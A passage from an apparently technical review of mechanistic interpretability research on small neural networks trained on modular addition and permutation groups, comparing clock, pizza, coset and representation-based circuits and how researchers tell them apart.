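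Two pizza networks with the same frequency can have different phases and still compute nearly the same scores, because the integral doesn't depend on the exact phases as long as they cover the circle evenly. For frequency 12, neighboring phases were about 0.054 radians, or 3°, apart on average. If a second network used that frequency with as many neurons, most of its neurons would have a close counterpart in the first, and reordering them could align them with those counterparts.

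### A second circle for opposite inputs

Adding more frequencies cannot rescue 7 + 1 when p = 12. Every odd frequency also places 7 and 1 opposite each other, and every even frequency places the candidates 2 and 8 at the same spot. But trained pizza networks have another remedy, which Zhong and colleagues call an "accompanying pizza". It is a second circle on which the inputs have twice the frequency, while the candidate answers keep the original one. Its score is

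−cos(x − y) · cos(x + y − z)

For 7 + 1, the angles x and y differ by 180°, so the first factor is 1 and 8, the right answer, gets the highest score. The second circle is strongest where the first one fails. When a and b are equal, the second circle lowers the right answer's score, but the first circle is at full strength. If the second circle contributed half as strongly as the first, the combined factor would stay between 0.5 and 0.75 for every pair, whereas the first circle's factor alone ranges from 0 to 1.

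Zhong and colleagues found an extra circle at double the frequency for each of their network's three main circles. Removing all three extra circles lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%, so they concluded that these circles matter little for the final predictions. Yip and colleagues found the same doubled frequency in about 84% of neurons and showed that it has a large effect on the scores, even if it rarely changes which score is highest. In their main network, the clock formula fitted the scores better than the pizza formula, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86. They then split each ReLU as ReLU(u) = u/2 + |u|/2. For the part of the scores that comes from the absolute value, the pizza formula fitted better, with an R² of 0.99 against 0.85.

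A network can therefore use the pizza circuit and still produce scores that look like a clock's, so the 95% fit to the clock formula that Nanda and colleagues found does not rule out a pizza circuit. Their finding that two attention heads multiply waves is better evidence for a clock, but it covers only two of the five frequencies. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) also found this overlap in artificial scores, where clock terms explained 81% of the variance in scores generated by the pizza formula and pizza terms explained 81% in scores generated by the clock formula.

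### Two measures for telling the circuits apart

Zhong and colleagues used two other measures to classify networks automatically. The first, gradient symmetricity, compares how the score of a candidate c responds to small changes in a's embedding and in b's embedding. Each response is a vector, and the measure is the cosine of the angle between the two, averaged over 100 random choices of a, b and c. In a pizza circuit only the sum of the embeddings matters, so the vectors are equal and the measure is 1. In a clock circuit, the response to a change in either embedding depends on the other embedding. Differentiating the clock's score gives a cosine of cos(x − y), which averages to 0 over all pairs.

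The measure was 0.99 for the network with constant attention and 0.33 for the one with ordinary attention. Constant attention makes the gradients nearly symmetric by design, so the 0.99 is weak evidence about what the network learned. The 0.33 rules out a pure pizza circuit, but it is also noticeably above the 0 of a pure clock.

The second measure, distance irrelevance, looks only at the scores of right answers. It is defined as

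q = (average over d of the standard deviation among pairs with a − b = d) / (standard deviation among all pairs)

A pure pizza circuit gives the right answer a score that depends only on the difference between a and b, so q is 0. A pure clock circuit gives every right answer the same score, so q is zero divided by zero. The q of a trained clock network therefore comes from the network's imperfections, and it is close to 1 if they are mostly unrelated to the difference between a and b.

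The constant-attention network had a distance irrelevance of 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85. Zhong and colleagues give typical ranges of 0 to 0.4 for pizzas and 0.4 to 1 for clocks, though they used 0.6 as the cutoff when they classified many networks at once. If the two measures disagree, they treat low distance irrelevance as decisive evidence for a pizza and high gradient symmetricity as evidence against a clock.

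High distance irrelevance alone is weak evidence for a clock. Zhong and colleagues trained a network without attention that receives the two embeddings side by side instead of added. Its distance irrelevance was very high, but the pattern of its scores differed from a clock's. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, networks trained on addition mod 31 scored between 0.976 and 0.990 under every learning rule tested. Those scores make a pizza circuit unlikely but don't show how the networks multiply.

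### How often each circuit appears

Zhong and colleagues then varied the architecture gradually between the two cases. They used the attention matrix αM + (1 − α)J, where M holds the usual attention weights, J is a matrix of ones, and the attention rate α ranges from 0 (constant attention) to 1 (ordinary attention). They trained one-layer transformers of width 128 (the number of coordinates in each embedding), with attention rates drawn at random between 0 and 1. In a second set of runs, they also varied the width from 32 to 512. They kept only the runs that answered every held-out question correctly.

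Pizzas were more common at low attention rates and clocks at high ones, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. In wider networks, the boundary was at a higher attention rate. Zhong and colleagues suggest this is because extra width makes the ordinary layers more capable, while each attention weight remains a single number. They also think that some networks near the boundary are hybrids, in which some circles work as clocks and others as pizzas.

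These comparisons cover only a minority of the networks. In the one-layer runs, 34.31% had circular embeddings by Zhong and colleagues' criterion. In the rest, the numbers lay along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of those networks for later work. Circular embeddings were rarer in transformers with two, three and four layers, at 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08% respectively. Zhong and colleagues plotted the individual runs but did not count how many were clocks and how many were pizzas. Such a count would depend on the range of attention rates and widths they sampled.

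### Clock and pizza networks in one loss landscape

The attention rate is part of the architecture, not a weight, so the same weights give a different function and a different loss at rate 0 than at rate 1. A pizza network trained at rate 0 and a clock network trained at rate 1 therefore belong to different loss landscapes. Because no loss barrier is defined between them, a test of loss barriers needs both circuits in a single architecture.

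The main sweep does not provide such a pair, since every run had its own attention rate. Zhong and colleagues also looked for a pizza under ordinary attention (attention rate 1). The trend in their results suggested that this would take a very wide network, so they tried a width of 1,024. After several attempts, they obtained a network with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995, a clear pizza by both measures. They did not report a clock at the same width.

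Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They trained 703 networks of each of several architectures on addition mod 59. The networks with ordinary attention all had the same size and training settings, so they differed only by chance. Yet their values on both measures ranged widely between the pizza-like and clock-like extremes, and overlapped substantially with those of the constant-attention networks. Zhong and colleagues' criteria would therefore probably label some networks of the same architecture as clocks and others as pizzas. However, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues do not report how many networks would get each label, and they argue that both labels describe a single algorithm.

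There is also a way to construct a suitable pair. A pizza network with constant attention can be rewritten exactly as a network with ordinary attention. Ordinary attention computes a score for each input from two sets of weights, called queries and keys, and then converts the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. If all query and key weights are zero, both inputs get a score of zero and an attention weight of ½. The matrix of ones in the constant-attention network gives each input a weight of 1 instead. Doubling the value weights, which determine what each head passes on, makes up the difference:

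½ · (2V)(Eₐ + E_b) = V(Eₐ + E_b)

Here V stands for the value weights, and Eₐ and E_b are the embeddings of a and b. All other weights are unchanged. The rewritten network gives the same scores as the original for every pair of inputs, so it has the same loss, and it lies in the same landscape as any clock network of that size trained at rate 1. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* uses the same technique for inputs that include an equals sign. Each of the three symbols then gets a weight of one third, so matching a matrix of ones would require tripling the value weights.

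The method does not extend directly to attention rates between 0 and 1, because a single ordinary head cannot in general reproduce the mixture of fixed and variable weights. Two heads can, if one attends uniformly and the other attends as before, but this doubles the number of heads. A clock network also cannot be rewritten as a network with constant attention, because constant attention cannot produce weights that depend on the inputs.

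The drawback of a rewritten pizza as a test case is that training at rate 1 did not produce it. Query and key weights affect the scores only through their product. When both are zero, a small change in either one alone has no effect, so gradient descent would leave them at zero even if nearby weights gave a lower loss. Perturbing the weights slightly at random and then training further would show whether the network remains a pizza. Without that check, a barrier between a rewritten pizza and a trained clock would be weak evidence for or against conjectures about the solutions SGD finds.

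The rewriting is also not unique. When the query weights are zero, attention is uniform for any key weights, including those of the clock network at the other end of the line. These versions all compute the same function, but the straight lines from them to the clock network pass through different blended networks, so the height of the barrier may depend on the version chosen.

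## Whether clock and pizza are two algorithms or one

How to interpret a barrier between a clock network and a pizza network depends on whether they use different algorithms, which one group of researchers denies. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that all the networks they trained follow a single abstract algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, largely the same team, go further, arguing that clock and pizza networks also represent their inputs in the same way. They have good evidence that the first layers of the two kinds are similar. The evidence for a single algorithm is weaker, because the networks' scores still differ and the proposed common algorithm is very general.

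### Neurons that add two waves

Both papers start from a model of what a neuron in the first hidden layer receives before it applies its ReLU. For a "simple neuron" of frequency k, this input is

cos(x + φ) + cos(y + ψ)

where x and y are again the angles of a and b, and φ and ψ are the neuron's two phases. The weight from the neuron to candidate c is proportional to cos(z + φ + ψ). The neurons that Yip and colleagues found in their pizza network are the special case in which φ and ψ are equal.

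A simple neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b without multiplying them. If attention did all the multiplying, as in a pure clock circuit, the neurons would receive cos(x + y + φ) instead. The dispute is therefore largely about whether the first-layer neurons of supposed clock networks are simple.

McCracken and colleagues fitted the formula to neurons in networks without attention and in transformers with constant and ordinary attention. They trained ten networks for each combination of learning rate and weight decay, then replaced the neurons' actual inputs with the fitted ones. Accuracy stayed at 100% over much of this grid. This is better evidence than a close fit alone, because it shows that sums of waves are enough to produce the right answers. But accuracy is a coarse measure, because a clock network could lose a small product term and still answer correctly, as pizza networks do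 without one.

### Narrowing down the answer

McCracken and colleagues use an analogy with the Chinese Remainder Theorem to explain how simple neurons find the answer. Under the theorem, a number's remainders can determine the number. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 satisfies both. Mathematicians call each of these evenly spaced sets a coset.

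A prime such as 59 has no factors to divide by, but each frequency still groups numbers that are close together on its dial. The pizza network that Zhong and colleagues examined used frequencies 44, 17 and 3, at which neighbors on the dial differ by 4, 7 and 20. If the right answer is 10, these are the candidates with the five highest scores at each frequency:

| Frequency | Top five candidates |
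|---|---|
| 44 | 2, 6, 10, 14, 18 |
| 17 | 3, 10, 17, 24, 55 |
| 3 | 10, 29, 30, 49, 50 |

Only 10 appears in every row. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. In their abstract algorithm, a network picks a few frequencies, uses neurons with various phases to favor approximate cosets that contain the answer, and adds up the results.

They also estimate how many frequencies this takes. If the frequencies are random and each contributes the clock's score, cos(x + y − z), then a network with more than ln p frequencies, where p is the modulus, has about an even chance that its margin exceeds 16% of the right answer's score. For p = 59, that means at least five frequencies. In their experiments, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of p under both constant and ordinary attention.

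The evidence for the analogy is mixed. When the modulus was 66, networks of every architecture learned frequencies that give exact cosets more often than others, as expected if they imitate the theorem. But 100,000 networks without attention, trained on addition mod 91, did not learn the frequencies that match its factors, 7 and 13, more often than others.

For a barrier test, the larger problem is that the abstract algorithm doesn't specify how a network comes to favor the right candidates, and clock and pizza circuits both favor them. McCracken and colleagues accept this and write that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can compute the features. They compare this to two programmers implementing the same search procedure, one with a linked list and the other with a queue. In an appendix, they use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves (the computational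 level) and the procedure it uses (the algorithmic level), and place their shared solution at the computational level. In the barrier question, "algorithm" means the procedure, so their result is compatible with clock and pizza being two algorithms.

The paper also offers an explanation for the non-circular embeddings that Zhong and colleagues left unexplained. In a network trained on addition mod 91, numbers formed a circle when the two plotted directions had the same frequency and a more complicated curve when the frequencies differed. Different frequencies account for the curves, but probably not for all the networks that Zhong and colleagues excluded. Their criterion checks whether each direction is close to a single wave, so a network with two clean waves of different frequencies would have passed.

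### Disc and torus

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues look at all the neurons of one frequency together. Their main theorem says what these neurons can jointly represent if they are all simple. When each neuron's two phases are equal, its input can be rewritten as

cos(x + φ) + cos(y + φ) = cos φ (cos x + cos y) − sin φ (sin x + sin y)

Whatever its phase, every neuron therefore receives a weighted sum of the same two numbers, cos x + cos y and sin x + sin y. These are twice the coordinates of the pizza circuit's midpoint, so the inputs to the whole group of neurons form a disc.

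When the two phases vary independently, the neurons receive mixtures of cos x, sin x, cos y and sin y. These four numbers give the positions of a and b separately, and their possible combinations form a torus, with one circle for each input.

Adding the coordinates of a to those of b flattens the torus into the disc, which is why Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues regard clock and pizza as members of one family. But the flattening loses information. On the twelve-hour dial, the questions 7 + 1, 8 + 2 and 9 + 3 are three separate points on the torus that all map to the center of the disc.

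The paper also remarks that the clock representation cannot occur under the theorem's assumptions. This is true but is weak evidence against the clock by itself, because the theorem assumes simple neurons, which have no product term. The case against the clock depends on measurements of trained networks.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined the two example networks that Zhong and colleagues released, one a pizza and the other a clock. They took the neurons of one frequency from each network and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. In both networks, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variance, the points formed a disc, and the neurons responded most strongly when a and b were close together on the dial. The clock network's neurons at this frequency therefore receive almost exactly what a pizza network's neurons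 would receive.

Two networks without attention served as comparisons. One, which adds the embeddings of a and b, gave the same disc. The other concatenates the embeddings, so it can weight them differently. Its variance was spread over four directions, with about 25% in each, as it would be for a torus.

### The comparison of 703 networks per architecture

In the larger experiment, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained each of the same four architectures 703 times. For every neuron, they found the pair (a, b) that activates it most, which lies on the diagonal a = b if the neuron's phases are equal. They then compared the architectures using the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures the difference between two distributions and is zero when they are identical.

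The table gives this discrepancy for the location of the strongest pair, its distance from the diagonal, and the two measures that Zhong and colleagues used to tell clocks from pizzas. Each comparison has its own scale, so only large differences between the numbers mean much.

| Architectures compared | Strongest pair | Distance from diagonal | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
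| Constant and ordinary attention | 0.034 | 0.071 | 0.775 | 0.208 |
| Adding and constant attention | 0.097 | 0.303 | 1.273 | 0.753 |
| Adding and ordinary attention | 0.124 | 0.389 | 0.969 | 0.708 |
| Concatenating and constant attention | 0.199 | 0.632 | 1.350 | 1.226 |
| Concatenating and ordinary attention | 0.172 | 0.570 | 1.236 | 1.099 |
| Adding and concatenating | 0.289 | 0.951 | 1.347 | 1.249 |

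The first two columns support the paper's claim, since the two attention types are close to each other and the concatenating network is the clear outlier. For the strongest pair, the main text gives an even smaller discrepancy between the attention types, 0.024. This difference is statistically significant, so the distributions are similar but not identical. The two types also had different learning rates and weight decay, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of attention.

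The results depend somewhat on how one locates a neuron's response. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used the center of the response instead of its peak, both attention types were further from the adding network (0.773 and 0.752) than from the concatenating one (0.702 and 0.639) in their distances from the diagonal. This may exaggerate the gap, because the adding network's neurons all lie exactly on the diagonal, so even a slight spread would count as a large difference. But it makes it harder to accept without qualification the claim that the adding network and both attention types are "nearly the same".

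A further test used Betti numbers, which count a shape's connected pieces, its loops and the voids it encloses. They are 1, 0 and 0 for a disc, 1, 1 and 0 for a circle, and 1, 2 and 1 for a torus. The researchers trained 100 networks of each type with one, two and three layers. In the first layer, the adding network and both attention types mostly gave discs, while the concatenating network gave a torus. Neurons fed by a pure clock would have given a circle, which would have contradicted the researchers' account.

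From the second layer on, all the architectures gave circles or discs. This is less informative, because any network that answers correctly has to sort its inputs by their sum, and the sums lie on a circle. The method also tends to miss small holes. When the researchers checked some apparent discs in the final scores by hand, all were rings.

### Similar first layers and different scores

Gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance, the older measures in the last two columns of the table, are harder to reconcile with a single algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues discuss them in an appendix, where they recompute gradient symmetricity over all 59³ combinations of a, b and c instead of a random 100. They argue that the measures "just identify" whether neurons have unequal phases. The mathematics of simple neurons supports them. With phases φ and ψ, a neuron's input equals

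2 cos((x − y + φ − ψ)/2) · cos((x + y + φ + ψ)/2)

If one adds up many such neurons with the integral from Yip and colleagues, those with the same phase difference φ − ψ together contribute a score proportional to

|cos((x − y + φ − ψ)/2)| · cos(x + y − z)

When all the phase differences are zero, this is the pizza's score. When they are spread evenly around the circle, the first factor averages to a constant, which leaves the clock's score. So a network can produce a clock's scores without attention and without multiplying any waves before its ReLU neurons. High distance irrelevance alone is therefore weak evidence for the clock circuit that Nanda and colleagues described.

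But the same calculation shows that the phases affect how the network works. The network has the pizza's weakness for inputs opposite each other on the dial when its phases are equal, but not when they are evenly spread. These could be called two versions of a single algorithm, but the difference determines which questions a network would get wrong if it lost all but one of its frequencies.

The appendix's results also don't fully support its conclusion. The appendix describes the two attention types as very close "under all metrics", but its table labels their 0.775 discrepancy in gradient symmetricity a very strong difference. It also describes both as "far from vector addition", which is hard to reconcile with the main text's claim that they and the adding network are nearly the same.

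Its better argument is that the two attention types overlap, so neither measure always tells them apart. But the same overlap would be expected if there were two algorithms and networks with ordinary attention could learn either. Zhong and colleagues themselves found a clear case of the pizza algorithm in a network with ordinary attention. The overlap is evidence against each architecture having its own algorithm, but not against there being two algorithms.

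When Zhong and colleagues left the released clock network only one circle, it did not fail at particular differences between a and b, whereas the pizza network did. This is puzzling because neurons that receive only points on a disc should have that weakness too.

The remaining variance, less than 1%, could explain part of this. Suppose all of it came from a product term, ε cos(x + y + φ′), added to the simple neuron's input. A term with 1% of the variance would have an amplitude of about 0.14. When p = 59, the disc part has a smaller amplitude, 0.05, at the two differences where the inputs are most nearly opposite. Its amplitude is already 0.16 at the next two differences, and it rises to 2 when a and b are equal. A small product term could therefore let the network answer the questions on which a disc fails, but it would not remove the dependence on a − b elsewhere, so it is not enough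 to explain this network's distance irrelevance of 0.85.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues find product terms in some first-layer neurons under ordinary attention, and they describe attention as a weak non-linearity. They attribute the wide range of the older measures in these networks to the frequencies learned and to how far the neurons' phases are from equal. Their analysis of the released clock network shows results for only one frequency, so other frequencies might behave differently, as they would in the hybrids that Zhong and colleagues suspected. In a standard transformer, the output of attention can also reach the final scores through a skip connection that bypasses the neurons, and measurements of neuron inputs would miss anything that takes this route.

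The common algorithm proposed in the paper is a map from the torus to the circle, which takes cos x, sin x, cos y and sin y to cos(x + y) and sin(x + y). On this view, different architectures reach the same result through different intermediate shapes. But this map is addition written in circular coordinates, and its formula is the clock circuit's second step. Any network that places its inputs on circles and answers correctly must approximate the map in some way, so having it in common cannot show that two networks use the same procedure.

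*Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a workshop abstract by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, describes the circuits in a way that fits the evidence better. It calls them "not distinct", but reports that both attention types have pizza-like neurons in the first layer and clock-like interactions in later layers and in the scores. If so, the networks differ in how much of each they contain, and labelling a network "clock" or "pizza" treats that difference of degree as a difference in kind.

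### Checks on networks with concatenated inputs

*Grokking Can Be Steered* provides independent evidence about the scores. It examines whether a network learns the same algorithm for addition mod 31 under different learning rules, such as different optimizers.

Because the clock and pizza formulas fit each other's scores so well, *Grokking Can Be Steered* measures how much the pizza terms explain once the clock terms are in the fit. For artificial pizza scores, the pizza terms explained a further 19% of the variance. For the trained networks, they never added more than 0.12%, about the same as for random noise. The networks' high distance irrelevance was also evidence against the pizza algorithm.

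The clock terms explained only 57% of the variance under the standard learning rule and 42% under a rule that equalized the learning signal across neurons. The unexplained part had a correlation of only 0.235 between runs of the standard rule, which gives little reason to suspect that the runs shared a second algorithm. Under both rules, the fitted clock formula alone classified every held-out pair correctly.

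These networks have no attention and receive their inputs side by side, like the outlier in the comparison of architectures. In such a network, independent phases would produce clock-like scores. The results therefore fit both the analysis of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues and that of Zhong and colleagues, and they do not settle what happens in transformers with ordinary attention. They do show that these networks consistently lack the pizza's extra factor across seeds and learning rules.

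### Two readings of the same barrier

One version of the conjecture takes "mechanism" to mean algorithm. A lasting barrier between clock and pizza networks supports that version if the networks use different algorithms, and refutes it if they use the same algorithm and only looked different.

The meaning of a zero barrier also depends on whether clock and pizza are two algorithms or one. If they are two, it would show that a straight line of low loss can join networks with different algorithms, so linear connectivity does not guarantee a shared algorithm. If they are one, a zero barrier would be the expected result, since the two networks share a mechanism.

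Comparing networks by their measured properties is safer than comparing them by the labels "clock" and "pizza". Researchers can measure phase differences and the size of any product term from a network's neurons without deciding what counts as an algorithm. The concatenating network suits this comparison because it can represent both the disc and the torus. If it gives a and b identical incoming weights, it depends only on the sum of their embeddings and works exactly like the adding network. Researchers could vary the phase differences while keeping the architecture and frequencies fixed, and test whether the barrier grows as those differences increase.

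## Circuits learned for the composition of permutations and other groups

Modular addition is one example of composition in a group. Researchers have also reverse-engineered small networks that learn other groups, most often groups of permutations. These networks are well suited to testing connectivity claims because two runs of the same architecture can solve the same task with different mathematical building blocks, which researchers can identify from the weights.

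A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into an element of the set. The rule must be associative, an identity element must leave every element it is combined with unchanged, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. In addition modulo p, the elements are the integers from 0 to p − 1, and the identity is 0.

### The permutations of three objects

There are six ways to rearrange three objects in a row: leave them alone, swap two of them (three ways), or shift all three around in a cycle (two ways). These six permutations form the group S₃. The product ab means doing b first, then a. Unlike in addition, the order matters. Starting from ABC, swapping the first two places and then the last two gives BCA, while the opposite order gives CAB.

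A representation assigns a matrix to each group element so that multiplying the matrices matches composing the elements. For S₃, these can be the 3 × 3 matrices that rearrange the coordinates of a vector. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) swaps the first two coordinates. All six matrices leave the vector (1, 1, 1) unchanged. Projecting the three coordinate unit vectors onto the plane perpendicular to it gives the corners of an equilateral triangle. Swaps reflect this triangle and cyclic shifts rotate it by 120°, so 2 × 2 matrices are enough to represent S₃.

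This two-dimensional representation is irreducible, meaning it doesn't split into smaller ones. S₃ has two other irreducible representations, both using single numbers. The trivial representation assigns 1 to every element, and the sign representation assigns −1 to swaps and 1 to the rest.

A coset is built from a subgroup, which is a smaller group inside the group. The two permutations in S₃ that leave the object in place 1 where it is, the identity and the swap of places 2 and 3, form a subgroup. Multiplying both by a fixed permutation gives a coset. If the fixed permutation is on the left, the cosets sort the six permutations into three pairs by where they send the object in place 1. If it is on the right, the cosets sort the permutations by which place supplies the object that ends up in place 1.

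### Multiplying matrices and taking a trace

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm that works for any finite group. The network looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) of some representation ρ and multiplies them, which gives ρ(ab). It then scores each candidate answer c by the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, of

ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹) = ρ(abc⁻¹)

If c is the right answer, abc⁻¹ is the identity, whose matrix has the largest possible trace. With the triangle representation of S₃, the right answer scores 2, the three candidates that differ from it by a swap score 0, and the two that differ by a cyclic shift score −1. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is twice the clock circuit's score, so the clock circuit is a special case.

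The network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely learned to compose the 120 permutations of five objects, the group S₅, from 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs. It had separate embeddings for the two inputs, a hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons and no attention. S₅ has seven irreducible representations: the trivial one, the sign, two of dimension four, two of dimension five and one of dimension six. One of the four-dimensional representations, called "standard", is the counterpart of the triangle. The other, "sign-standard", is the standard multiplied by the sign.

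The sign and the standard representation accounted for almost all the variance in this network's embeddings. Their traces explained 84.8% of the variance in its scores, and using only the traces as scores lowered the test loss by 70%. Removing the standard representation of ab from the hidden layer raised the loss from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 from guessing uniformly.

There is less evidence for the multiplication step. For the sign, the network only needs to multiply numbers u and v that equal 1 or −1, for which |u + v| − |u − v| = 2uv. Chughtai and colleagues found ReLU neurons that compute these absolute values in pairs, as in the pizza circuit. They did not work out how the other neurons would multiply 4 × 4 matrices. In those neurons, the entries of ρ(ab) explained 11.3% of the variance, while the entries of ρ(a) and ρ(b) explained 76.7%.

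### Representations that vary with the seed

Chughtai and colleagues then trained networks with and without attention on seven groups, with four random seeds each. By their measures, every network used the trace algorithm, but the representations they used varied from seed to seed. The table shows their transformers for S₅ and for A₅, the group of all 60 permutations in S₅ with sign 1. A₅ has two three-dimensional representations, labeled 3a and 3b here.

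| Group | Seed | Representations learned | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| S₅ | 1 | sign, sign-standard | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| S₅ | 2 | sign, sign-standard | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| S₅ | 3 | sign, standard | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| S₅ | 4 | sign, standard | 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| A₅ | 1 | 3a, 3b | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| A₅ | 2 | 3a, 3b | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| A₅ | 3 | 3a, 3b, one of dimension five | 0.195 |
| A₅ | 4 | standard | 8.1 × 10⁻⁸ |

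The A₅ networks from seeds 1 and 4 have no representation in common, though both solve the task almost perfectly. The S₅ networks from seeds 1 and 3 share only the sign representation, which cannot solve the task alone because it rules out only half of the candidates.

In 50 further runs on S₅ without attention, networks most often learned two representations, typically the sign and the standard. None learned the six-dimensional one. Chughtai and colleagues had expected dimension to predict which representations a network learns, but networks learned the standard far more often than sign-standard, which has the same dimension. They concluded that universality holds only in a weak form, in which all networks learn circuits from one family but which of those circuits each network learns is somewhat arbitrary.

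### Eliminating candidates with cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) came to a different conclusion in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, after training 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆ with the same attention-free architecture. They noticed that the signal a neuron gets from either input takes only a few values, one for each coset of some subgroup.

A neuron for S₃ can illustrate Stander and colleagues' circuit. It detects whether ab moves the object in place 3 to place 1. Suppose b contributes −2, 0 or 2 to the neuron when it moves that object to place 1, 2 or 3, and a contributes 2, 0 or −2 when the object it moves to place 1 comes from place 1, 2 or 3. The contributions cancel exactly when the two places match, which is when ab moves the object from place 3 to place 1. If they don't cancel, either this neuron or a partner with the opposite signs becomes active and lowers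 the scores of all candidates that would make this move. Neurons for other pairs of places rule out other candidates, until only the right answer is left. For S₅ there are 25 pairs of places, and their example uses five values from −4 to 4.

Removing the neurons that did not fit the coset pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks. Neurons that tracked the same coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 0.81. The correlation was about zero for neurons that tracked different cosets of related subgroups, even though such neurons often use the same representation. Apart from the sign representation, Stander and colleagues found no evidence of stored matrices or matrix multiplication.

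The coset circuit can also explain why traces fit the scores so well. The trace of a 3 × 3 permutation matrix is the number of objects that the permutation leaves in place. The trace for abc⁻¹ is therefore the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place, which equals the number of these cosets that they share. In S₃, this count is 3 for the right answer, 1 for candidates that differ from it by a swap, and 0 for those that differ by a cyclic shift. Each count is one more than the trace in the triangle representation. As with clock and pizza, a good fit to the scores is not enough to identify the procedure that produced them.

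Stander and colleagues therefore altered the networks in ways that should help or harm a coset circuit. But *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) repeated these interventions on networks trained on addition mod 53. Because 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are the identity and the whole group, so a coset circuit is impossible. The table gives averages over 128 networks for each task.

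| Intervention | S₅: accuracy | S₅: loss | Mod 53: accuracy | Mod 53: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.55% | 0.071 |
| Swap the two embeddings | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs' signals | 100% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.69% | 0.066 |
| Reverse the sign of the left signal only | 0% | 22.4 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 3.7 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
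| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.80% | 1.79 |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.17% | 0.780 |

The mod 53 networks started from a higher loss because they had less training, but every intervention that clearly changed the S₅ results changed theirs in the same direction. The success of the interventions is weak evidence for the coset circuit, although different results could have counted against it.

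The comparison does not rule out a looser version of the coset account. McCracken and colleagues link cyclic and permutation groups through approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers close together on a frequency's dial. Approximate cosets also exist for addition mod 53, so on their view the two sets of results should look alike.

### A circuit that uses both

Wu and colleagues found that the neurons use representations and cosets together. Their circuit relies on a set of vectors that the representation's matrices merely permute, such as the three corners of the triangle for S₃. The standard representation of S₅ has a set of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The circuit has a neuron for every pair of vectors u and v in the set, including pairs in which u and v are the same, and gives candidate c the score

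−Σ uᵀρ(c)v · ReLU[uᵀρ(a)w − wᵀρ(b)v]

where the sum runs over all pairs and w is a fixed vector that all the neurons share. The matrix ρ(b) takes the corner v to some corner, and ρ(a) takes some corner to u. If these two intermediate corners are the same, then ab takes v to u, the two terms in the brackets cancel, and the neuron is silent. If the neuron is active, ab does not take v to u, and the output weight −uᵀρ(c)v lowers the score of every c that does.

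Suppose the triangle's corners have length 1 and their products with w are 1, 0 and −1. The circuit then gives the right answer a score of 2, two wrong candidates 0.5 each, and the other three −1 each. The traces would be 2, 0, 0, 0, −1 and −1, which explain 80% of the variance in the circuit's scores. This may be why traces never fully explained the scores of the S₅ networks. Chughtai and colleagues found that traces explained 84.8% of the variance in one network's scores but only 59% in another with the same two representations. They attributed the remainder to imperfect multiplication by ReLU neurons, but the circuit of Wu and colleagues would leave a remainder even if it worked perfectly.

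Both earlier accounts need correction in light of the new circuit. Representation matrices do appear in the weights, but the neurons test for cancellation instead of performing general matrix multiplication. Cosets appear because all permutations that take v to the same corner form a coset. However, the cosets alone do not determine the values a neuron assigns to them, and many choices of values that cancel correctly would still give a network poor margins.

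Cosets also do not explain why each neuron uses a single irreducible representation, since a function that is constant on cosets usually mixes several. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* explains this by proving that, under an idealized version of gradient descent from random starting weights, each neuron of a two-layer network almost surely converges to a single irreducible representation.

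The circuit also explains the preference for some representations over others that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The smallest suitable set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for sign-standard, so complete circuits need 25 and 100 neurons respectively. Across the representations of S₅, the size of this set predicts how often networks learn each one. The six-dimensional representation would need 400 neurons, more than the 128 in these networks, which may be why no run learned it. However, one of the networks without attention learned the standard, sign-standard and a five-dimensional representation. Complete circuits for all three would need at least 161 neurons, so at least one of that network's circuits must have been incomplete.

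### Proving that an explanation is complete enough

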